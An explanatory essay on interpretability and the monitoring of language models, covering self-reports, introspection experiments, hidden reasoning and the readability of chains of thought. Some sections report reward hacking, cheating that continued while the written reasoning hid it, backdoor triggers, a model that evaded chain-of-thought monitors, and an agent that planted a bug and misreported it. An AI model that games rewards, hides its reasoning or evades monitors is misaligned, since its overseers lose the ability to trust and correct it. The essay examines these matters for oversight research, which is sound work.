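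### Starting with a readable model

Rudin thinks that people who make high-stakes decisions shouldn't be in the position of extracting anything. She argues that they should use a model that is readable from the start, for roughly these reasons:

1. An explanation fitted to an unreadable model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, we could use the explanation and discard the model.
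2. When an explanation might be wrong about the case in front of us, we can't rely on it, or on the model that it explains.
3. Where the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests, readable models are usually about as accurate as unreadable ones.
4. So for high-stakes decisions on such data, there is little to gain from an unreadable model and much to lose.

Rudin's main example is an alternative to COMPAS that a learning program produced from data on Florida defendants. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses over 130 pieces of information, and the two are about equally accurate on the Florida data. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least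 one mistake. A judge can see that the three rules ignore how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and many judges may not know this.

The program that found the rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the loss of accuracy that we would accept to have one rule fewer. With λ at 0.01, a list of three rules that is wrong 35% of the time scores 0.38, and a list of ten rules that is wrong 32% of the time scores 0.42, so the program prefers the shorter list. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

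The first premise is too strong. A description can be exact about part of what a model does, such as the statement that an extra yes vote can never defeat the council's motion. An imperfect description can also reveal a fault. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine and was unrelated to the patient's body. She grants that even an explanation fitted afterwards would have exposed this. Her argument is much stronger against using such an explanation to justify a decision about one person.

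Craven and Shavlik's results are evidence against the third premise. Their networks were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data on all four problems, even though the inputs were things like medical facts and votes. On the heart data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and a standard tree 71.0%. But Rudin can reply that the standard method picks one question at a time and often misses the best tree. TREPAN's tree, with no more than 15 questions, was right 81.8% of the time, so a hospital could use it and lose less than three percentage points of accuracy. The hospital would still have needed the network to find the tree, but Rudin accepts unreadable models as a step towards readable ones.

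Her argument is harder to apply to photographs, sound and ordinary language, where the inputs aren't meaningful facts. She acknowledges that deep networks brought large gains in computer vision and that it is less clear there what a readable model would be. She still thinks researchers can build in some readability without losing accuracy, for example by having the model compare a picture with known cases. No readable model comes close to a large language model at translating a contract or answering a patient's question in English.

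Rudin's proposed law allows for this by forbidding an unreadable model in certain high-stakes decisions only if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task, so that customers could decide whether the difference justifies using an unreadable one. Either would be a form of the selective requirement. She admits that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that a law applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. The stronger version would also work only if someone looked for a readable alternative, and a company that sells the unreadable model has no reason to look.

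A readable model still lacks the reasons behind its rules, a problem Clancey found in MYCIN. The Florida rules give no reason why men of 18 to 20 are more likely to be arrested. If these men commit more crimes, the rule may keep working for years. If the police were stopping more young men at the time, the rule could become wrong as soon as the police change their practice. A court official who has only the three rules can't tell which explanation is correct.

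## Whether language models can state what training taught them

The network that holds a language model's compiled knowledge can also write English, so an inspector can ask it what it has learned to do. This is not possible with AlphaZero, which outputs only chess moves. If the language model's answers were reliable, they would be declarative counterparts to its compiled knowledge and would take almost no work to produce.

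A correct answer is not enough to show that a language model reliably reports what training taught it. Suppose a driver correctly says that she brakes too late at junctions. She may feel herself hesitate before pressing the pedal. She may have noticed that she often stops past the line and inferred the reason, as a passenger could. Or she may be repeating what her instructor told her. If she starts braking earlier, she would feel the difference at once and see it in where she stops within days, but she could keep repeating the instructor's remark for years.

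A language model could likewise report correctly on itself by reading its own state, by inferring the answer from its behaviour, or by having learned to give that answer. It doesn't need a document about itself to learn the answer, because training that changes what a model does may change how it describes itself as a side effect.

### Habits that nobody described

The experiments on this question grew out of work by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) in *Connecting the Dots*. They *fine-tuned* a language model (trained an existing model further) on examples giving the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards the model could identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no example said so and the prompt contained no distances. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

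Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, applied the same idea to a model's own habits. They fine-tuned models on choices between a safe payment and a gamble. The right answer was always the gamble, and no example described it as risky. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Another model, fine-tuned to write code with security holes, reported that its code was insecure. In a third test, models learned to steer a conversation until the user said a particular word, such as "ring", and then had to identify that word.

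In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests on models whose weights anyone can download. They limited fine-tuning to a very small change in one layer. Even so, they classed 100% of the answers about risk as accurate self-descriptions, along with 85% of those about code, and 66% and 56% of those for two words in the conversation game.

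They then replaced the fine-tuning with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They adjusted the vector only to produce the trained behaviour, such as choosing the gamble, but it also produced the self-descriptions, at rates of 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. A single shift towards risk apparently affects both what the model chooses and how it describes itself. Similarly, someone raised to admire daring might take gambles and call herself daring without reviewing her decisions.

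This favours the explanation that the models learned to say it. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vector for risk had little effect on answers about code, and vice versa. They concluded that the models have no unified self-awareness. That conclusion seems less secure, because a vector that pushes towards risk contains nothing about code. We wouldn't expect it to help with questions about code even if the model had some general way of examining itself.

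One-word answers are also easy to get right by accident, since a model has only two ways to describe its attitude to risk. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder test. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose whichever option had the higher value of

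score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value for that attribute, on a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weight is 60 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, and two condos are equal in everything else. The first has 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height, which contribute 54 − 32 = 22 to its score. The second has 0.5 and 0.1, which contribute 30 − 4 = 26. Macbeth therefore chooses the second condo, which is darker and has a lower ceiling. Common sense doesn't help anyone guess these weights, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

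Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, without showing them any weights. They used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a decision as Macbeth and report only how heavily each attribute counted. A correlation of 1 between the reported and learned weights would mean they rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

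| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they accounted for about 55%. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had. For 100 new characters, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The best result for people in a comparable test is about 0.80.

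The models couldn't have inferred the weights from choices in the conversation, since they hadn't made any there. But Plunkett and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on the choices may also have given the models a disposition to report the right weights without introspection. The reports would still be useful for some purposes. If a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, an inspector could ask the model how much missed payments count, then change the number of missed payments on a thousand test applications and compare the results with its answer. The model's report would suggest what to test, and a correlation of 0.54 makes it a fairly good suggestion.

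*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) gives more reason to think that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. The researchers trained each model to predict properties of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict that behaviour from the same data. Each model predicted itself better than the other models could, and when the researchers changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too. This would be surprising if the model were only repeating a description it had learned.

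The model may still have inferred the answer from its own simulated behaviour. To predict the second letter of its reply, a model could compute the reply as usual and output just that letter. The refrigerator robot did something similar when it imagined a pot of hot soup. An inspector could learn from such a prediction what the model will do in a case she describes, but not why, and she would still have to think of the case.

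### Carrying the one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the circuits that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, so the model's explanation of its method can be checked in a way that a person's can't. One path estimates the sum. Another works out only the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This explanation is an invention in the sense used earlier. It describes well how people add, which the model had presumably learned from textbooks and lessons, but the model had learned from examples to add in a different way.

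The school method might match nearly all of the model's answers, but it doesn't describe how the model computes them. A programmer who used it to repair a mistake would search the network for a carried 1 that the circuits don't contain. She also couldn't have rejected the explanation by assuming that networks never carry a 1, because the small network that Michaud and colleagues converted into a program did.

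Other models add by other unfamiliar methods. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating from one point to another, as the hand of a clock moves from 6 to 2 when eight hours pass. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that adds on several such circles at once. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Enough of these remainders identify 14. Few people add this way, so a model that learned to explain addition from human writing would have had almost no accurate descriptions of its own method to copy.

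This suggests that a model's account of its method should be distrusted when training has found a method that no one had described. A borrowed explanation will then be wrong, and it will probably sound just as confident as one for a method that people use and write about, which may happen to be correct.

### Facts that run in one direction

ACT-R can use a stored addition fact in any direction, but its compiled rule for addition runs only forwards. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models can similarly recall a fact more reliably in one direction than in the other. GPT-4 was correct 79% of the time when asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but 33% of the time when given the parent and asked for the famous child.

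The internet contains far more pages about Tom Cruise than about his mother, which might explain that gap. Berglund and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who had composed it, the models were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one. They could reason in both directions from a fact stated in the conversation, but could use a fact learned in training only in the direction in which it had been written.

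Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, so that the mother also appeared before the son. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called LLaDA to fill in words missing from anywhere in a text, instead of predicting the next word. Its accuracy at supplying the previous and next lines of Chinese poems was much more even than GPT-4o's. The reversal curse is therefore largely a result of how a model learns, not a permanent limit on networks. But developers who train on reversed text have to prepare it beforehand, so a habit learned from ordinary examples may still work in only one direction.

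That matters for self-reports because training usually runs from a situation to a response, while an inspector often needs to start from the response and ask which situation produces it. Betley and colleagues trained some models to behave differently only when a particular phrase, called a trigger, appeared in the question. The models could sometimes indicate that they had a hidden habit, but by default they couldn't write out the trigger. Betley and colleagues suggested the reversal curse as a cause. An inspector looking for sabotage would most want to know the trigger, which is what these models were worst at reporting.

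### Detecting an injected concept

To test whether a model can read its own state, researchers must first know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore inserted a known state. He recorded a model's internal activity when it dealt with a concept and subtracted its average activity for other concepts, which left a pattern for that concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", added the pattern to its activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it detected one.

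Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept on about 20% of trials, and that less capable models did much worse. The low number of false alarms matters more than the low detection rate, because a model that guessed would also claim to detect injections on trials without any. Nobody had trained the models for this task, so they hadn't simply learned the right answers.

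Critics have proposed simpler explanations, such as that adding a strong pattern to a network might just make it more likely to answer yes to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by injecting concepts and also asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The injections pushed the model towards yes on those too, and stronger injections increased this bias without making the model better at detecting them. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) likewise found that a general shift in the answers could fully explain success on yes-or-no tests. But when asked which of ten sentences had received an injection, the same small model did far better than chance, though only when the injection was in an early layer. A bias towards yes can't explain that result.

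In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked what the successful models were detecting. An injection in the original test also made the trial unusual, so a model could pass just by noticing that something was odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original test, frequently reported these as injections. Even when given a separate answer for manipulation by text, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

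Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude model from the original study because it isn't available outside Anthropic. They also set a high standard for introspection, requiring that the model represent something about its internal state and not merely respond to it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever total activity passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate, but we wouldn't say it had examined anything.

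An inspector might be content with that rule, but she needs to know what triggers the model's reports. If a model reports tampering whenever a user writes something strange, she'll get false alarms from ordinary customers, and she won't discover this from a test that includes only unremarkable conversations and injections.

Later work has made the simplest explanations less likely for some models. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates with no false positives across a variety of prompts. They traced detection to many components working together rather than to a single direction of activity that favours yes. The ability appeared only after the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Suppressing the activity that makes a model refuse requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained steering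 vector improved it by about 75%, so models may detect more than they normally report. These results answer the objection that the models are merely biased towards yes, but not the objection that they detect only that something is unusual.

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave most of the original question unanswered. An injected concept is part of the network's current activity, like the contents of Soar's working memory. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, which are more like Soar's rules. Soar can read its working memory but not its rules. Similarly, a language model that could name every active concept might still be unable to report how it adds numbers.

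### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how activity that a model can report differs from activity that it can only use. They worked mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which many specialised processes work separately and outside awareness. According to the theory, a thought becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of these processes can read.

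A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for each word. The researchers took one layer at a time and calculated how a small change in those numbers would affect the words that the model produces then or later. They averaged this over 1,000 varied texts. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the result gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

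scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of numbers at that layer, J is the average effect of that layer on the last one, and W is the part of the model that turns the last layer into words. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity tends to make the model say at some point, though not necessarily next. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the *J-lens*. They use the term *J-space* for the part of the activity that a small number of these word patterns can account for. It usually involves about 25 patterns at once, and never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activity.

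The researchers tested whether the model reports from the J-space by changing its contents. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, the model answered "soccer", and the pattern for soccer was active just before it answered. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". They also split the model's full pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for about 6 or 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part moved the new answer into the model's top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

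The J-space also holds reasoning steps that the model doesn't write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. The pattern for "spider" was active, and swapping it for the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping patterns produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. The same content can also serve several processes, which is part of what makes a form declarative. Swapping France for China could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, although swaps like this worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101.

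Other abilities didn't depend on the J-space at all. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers exchanged the pattern for "Spanish" for the one for "French":

- Asked which language the passage was in, it answered French.
- Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.
- Asked to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish.

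The information that governed its writing was somewhere else in the network, out of reach of the exchange.

A second test used text with a fixed line width, where the model has to keep track of the length of each line to know when to start a new one. While the model was continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear and the model answered 46. The same replacement changed its answer to 65. When asked for just the first letter of the number, it answered F without the replacement and S with it.

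So information outside the J-space can still be reportable, because a question can bring it in. Here the question brought in a result, the length of the line. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether the model could report how it kept count, and the addition example suggests that it might have invented an answer. In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they found that 21, then 42, then 49 became prominent in successive layers. A model could in principle report these steps accurately and still give a false account of how it added 4 and 17.

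Removing the most active word patterns had a similarly uneven effect. The model could still judge whether a review was favourable, pick out the odd item in a list and find an answer in a given passage. Its score on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. It also did worse on arithmetic word problems, though much less so when it wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, so they can't tell an inspector what a model will be unable to report.

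The method is also limited to concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, appears as two separate words. Its output is an unordered list of words that doesn't show how they relate. If "payment", "late" and "refuse" all appear while a model screens a loan application, the model may be about to refuse because a payment was late, or it may have ruled out refusing over one late payment. Because the list isn't a statement, no one can check whether it is true or combine it with other statements.

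An inspector can still use the J-lens without asking the model anything. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" during ordinary requests. Those words would have justified an investigation, but their absence wouldn't show that the model was safe. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does. Such a habit would be compiled knowledge in the strictest sense, and both the J-lens and the model's own reports could miss it.

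Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. The company invited outside commentary, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory of the brain. They discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and their questions partly prompted some of the later experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves experience, and using the findings for inspection does not depend on the answer.

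Their last experiment complicates any plan to train models to report on themselves. They stopped a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, partway through tasks and asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do next. They trained it only on good answers to these questions, then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the word patterns about ethics and reflection that the training had strengthened, the score rose back to 0.22.

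Training the model to say something had changed what it did. This is welcome if the statement is about honesty, but awkward for someone who only wants an accurate description of the model. If a bank trains its screening model to report that missed payments count for little, the model may start to give them less weight, and the report would become more accurate because the decisions had moved towards it. The bank would have to measure the decisions again after the training and compare the report with the new measurements.

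## When written reasoning is trained away

The bank could also have its screening model work through each application in writing before deciding. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a language model might write 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then 48 + 360 = 408, and answer 408. The model reads its earlier lines as it writes later ones, so it can use the 48 in the final sum. A person or a monitoring program can also read these lines.

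A chain of thought is declarative, but it records only one run. The lines about 12 and 34 don't contain a general method for multiplying, and they don't show how the model got 48, which came from its weights. If the bank's model writes "three missed payments last year, so refuse", the bank has a possible reason for one refusal, but it can't tell whether two missed payments would have led to the same decision. An inspector could work out a likely rule from a thousand of these records, but the rule would describe the model only approximately.

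Writing out reasoning steps takes time and money. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a model wrote seventy tokens (words, digits or pieces of words) of working to multiply two five-digit numbers. Developers therefore have the same motive to compile a model's reasoning as programmers had to use compilers in the 1950s.

### Ways of dropping the steps

The simplest way to train away written reasoning is to have the model reason in writing, discard the reasoning, and train the model on only the questions and final answers so that it answers immediately. A developer can leave out questions on which the model's answer keeps changing when it reasons in writing.

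*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* describes a method in which one network, the teacher, learns to write out its reasoning steps. A second network learns to predict the teacher's internal activity from the question alone, so the system can answer without writing the steps.

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) observes that written steps show a model how to do a task during training and hold its intermediate results when it later does the task. The method keeps the first use and gradually removes the second. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write "84 + 063" before its answer. These are the partial products 48 and 360 with their digits reversed, so that the units come first. The researchers then remove these six symbols over six stages of further training, until the model goes straight from the question to the answer.

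This looks like Anderson's composition, which also merges steps that a learner used to take separately. But ACT's merged production can be printed and read, while the result here is a set of weights. Nothing forces the finished network to compute 48 and 360 internally, and it may have learned a different method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for addition.

A developer could keep the first-stage model, which still writes out its reasoning, as a slow reference copy. Any answer on which it disagreed with the fast model could then be checked. If they agreed, the written reasoning would show one way to reach the answer, but it would come from a different network, and further training of the fast model would make the two less alike.

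*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, Coconut, that removes the words from a model's reasoning but keeps the intermediate steps. Normally a language model converts the numbers from its last layer into a token, which it reads back in. Coconut feeds the numbers back in directly. They can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a word commits the model to one. To work out whether Ann is descended from Carl, for example, a model that reasons in words has to follow either her mother's family or her father's first, but Coconut can in principle follow both together. Hao and colleagues report that it did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that need a lot of search, and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation.

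An inspector of such a model has no text to read and would have to interpret the numbers with something like the J-lens. A related method, CODI, keeps a closer connection to words. It trains the model to match, at particular steps, the internal activity of a teacher that does write its reasoning. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), this encourages the hidden steps to inherit the structure of the written ones. It doesn't guarantee that they will. The study ran both methods on GPT-2, a Llama model with about a billion weights and a Qwen model with about four billion, all small by current standards.

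Later work suggests that much written reasoning is unnecessary for getting the right answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) prompted models that normally reason at length to skip the reasoning and go straight to a solution. Its measure was *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. As k increased, the models matched or beat their results with long reasoning and used far fewer tokens. This comparison is fair for tasks such as programming, where a test can identify the successful attempt. It is less relevant to a bank that has to make one decision about each applicant. The models also still wrote solutions, which for a mathematics problem can contain a good deal of working.

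The largest savings come from changing the network's design. Most language models are *Transformers*, in which each token passes once through a stack of layers. A *looped* Transformer sends each token through some of the layers more than once before writing anything. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that looped Transformers have matched standard ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Those figures are for the method in general, not for any commercial model. But OpenAI has used a limited form of looping in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026.

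### The argument for keeping reasoning readable

Before Astra, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations had warned against losing written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A Transformer can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes something, so any sufficiently long reasoning has to pass through its chain of thought.
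2. By default, people can understand this text, because models learn from human writing to use words much as we do.
3. Many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage that involves planning ahead, would probably require long reasoning.
4. If training rewards only the final result, a model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look harmless.
5. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can therefore catch misbehaviour that a monitor of actions alone would miss.
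6. Changes in training or design could destroy this advantage, and methods that look inside the network are not yet ready to replace it.
7. Developers should therefore measure how well they can monitor their models' reasoning, and consider this when they decide what to train and release.

The first premise depends on how information moves through a Transformer. It passes from lower layers to higher ones and can get back to the bottom only as a written token. Suppose a model can take at most three steps in one pass through its layers, and a problem needs 12 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The model needs at least four passes, so it must write down at least three intermediate results.

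Models also write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. They consider this habit a weaker basis for monitoring, because a model could lose it without losing any ability.

The third premise is the least secure. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Some dangerous actions may not, they note, especially once people routinely trust these systems with important tasks. For example, a model that approves payments could do a lot of damage with one wrong approval, without a long chain of reasoning.

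There is experimental evidence for the fourth premise, at least of what happens when developers break the rule. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model in training for writing thoughts about cheating. Most of the cheating continued, but the model stopped revealing its intentions. Training what a model writes doesn't always have this result, since training Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect honestly made its behaviour more honest. The results may differ because the penalty left the reward for cheating unchanged. OpenAI recommended leaving the chain of thought alone and having a separate model summarise it if customers need to see something presentable.

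The requirement to keep reasoning readable is therefore selective and flexible. Korbak and colleagues allow a developer to accept somewhat less readable reasoning in exchange for a much better behaved model, provided the developer has measured the loss of readability.

### How much fits in one pass

The compiled multiplication model doesn't refute the first premise, even though it once wrote intermediate steps and now answers without them, using the same number of layers. The premise is about reasoning that is too long for the layers, and a task that a model currently solves in writing may be short enough for them. Training packed the multiplication into steps that the network could take in one pass. It couldn't have done this for a calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow.

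The premise still holds, but it offers less protection than it seems to. Whether a model must write out its reasoning to do a task depends on how it has learned to do that task, so a task that once required writing may not require it after more training.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the limit precise by defining a model's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret. The paper gives upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and comes with a program that calculates them for other networks. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for which steps count as interpretable. By its measure, depth in models with public weights has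 grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. The paper recommends that developers report the depth of their models.

A developer can calculate this measure before training from the model's design and its planned training and use, and ordinary later training doesn't change it. This makes the measure easy to check, but it also means that distilling reasoning into the weights doesn't affect it. The measure gives the longest hidden reasoning that could occur, and distillation changes how much a model manages to do within that limit. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitoring.

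Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to worries about GPT-6 Astra's looped layers by saying that the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* then tested what the model could do within that depth. It used 24 prompts, most of which required several facts in sequence, and told the model to answer immediately. In one set, the model had to identify Belgrade, recall the inventor its airport is named for, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Each version of the question made the city harder to identify.

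| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, and the capital furthest downstream that the question describes | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, and the longest river through it | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's software reported no hidden reasoning tokens on any of the 540 attempts by each model. Astra never did worse than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The author estimates that Astra could manage about four or five steps and Sol two or three. The author suspects that looping helps because it gives the network a second chance to look up a fact after finding the one before it.

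This was an informal test by one person, who chose the most instructive questions to show. A model might also skip a step, for instance by associating the Danube and airports directly with the inventor. But accuracy fell steadily as the chain got longer, as we would expect if Astra were taking each step. Five steps are far fewer than a complicated plan would need, so the first premise probably still holds for such plans. However, the gap has narrowed, and nobody knows how many steps a seriously harmful action takes.

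### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI agrees that the margin has shrunk. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, listed a decline in monitorability among the main things to know about the release. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent text, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. A model can behave better even as its reasoning becomes less readable, but the improvement is then harder to confirm.

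The company's earlier article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control as a safeguard. Astra's system card, the technical report published with the model, called the drop in monitorability "substantial". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra's monitorability score was lower than Sol's for most output lengths, so shorter reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

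Three days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other models, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing anything. He didn't include the looped design, and had written on X that monitoring might get harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. A later report by Inc. Russia on research at OpenAI, covering its models from GPT-5 to Astra, lists design choices among the causes, along with training methods and attempts to save computing. It also mentions an earlier finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing to run, so a company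 that answers millions of questions has a financial reason to choose the stronger model.

Pachocki also said that in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, OpenAI scores the results and tries not to supervise the reasoning that led to them. The language models that act as graders should therefore ignore the chain of thought. But OpenAI has admitted that graders saw it during some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence that this mistake did not damage monitorability, and mostly agrees with its analysis of the consequences. Outsiders learned of the mistake because OpenAI disclosed it. They would have found it hard to tell from a finished model whether its reasoning had been graded.

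Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three of the researchers who had signed the 2025 warning. According to Understanding AI, Korbak believes he was dismissed for raising concerns about monitoring. OpenAI denies this and accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information. In their open letter, they ask companies not to reduce monitorability any further while relying on it for safety. This is stricter than the 2025 paper's recommendation that developers weigh any loss of monitorability against other benefits.

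Pachocki also co-wrote that paper. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the EU's code of practice turns the reporting the paper recommended into a filing to the AI Office.

### If the written reasons are not the real ones

All this effort may be protecting something unreliable, because a chain of thought, like a self-report, can be unfaithful. Suppose the bank's model writes that it is refusing an application because of three missed payments, when the deciding factor was the applicant's postcode. The chain of thought would be readable but would mislead the inspector. Korbak and colleagues accept that written reasoning is an incomplete account of what the network does, and cite several studies that found this.

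One reply is that a monitor doesn't need a complete account. If a model writes that it is about to sabotage a task, somebody can stop it and investigate, even if the text omits half its reasons. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. One policy specialist told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. For this purpose, researchers now often measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a chain of thought on *legibility* and *coverage*, roughly whether a reader can follow it and whether it includes the reasoning the answer required.

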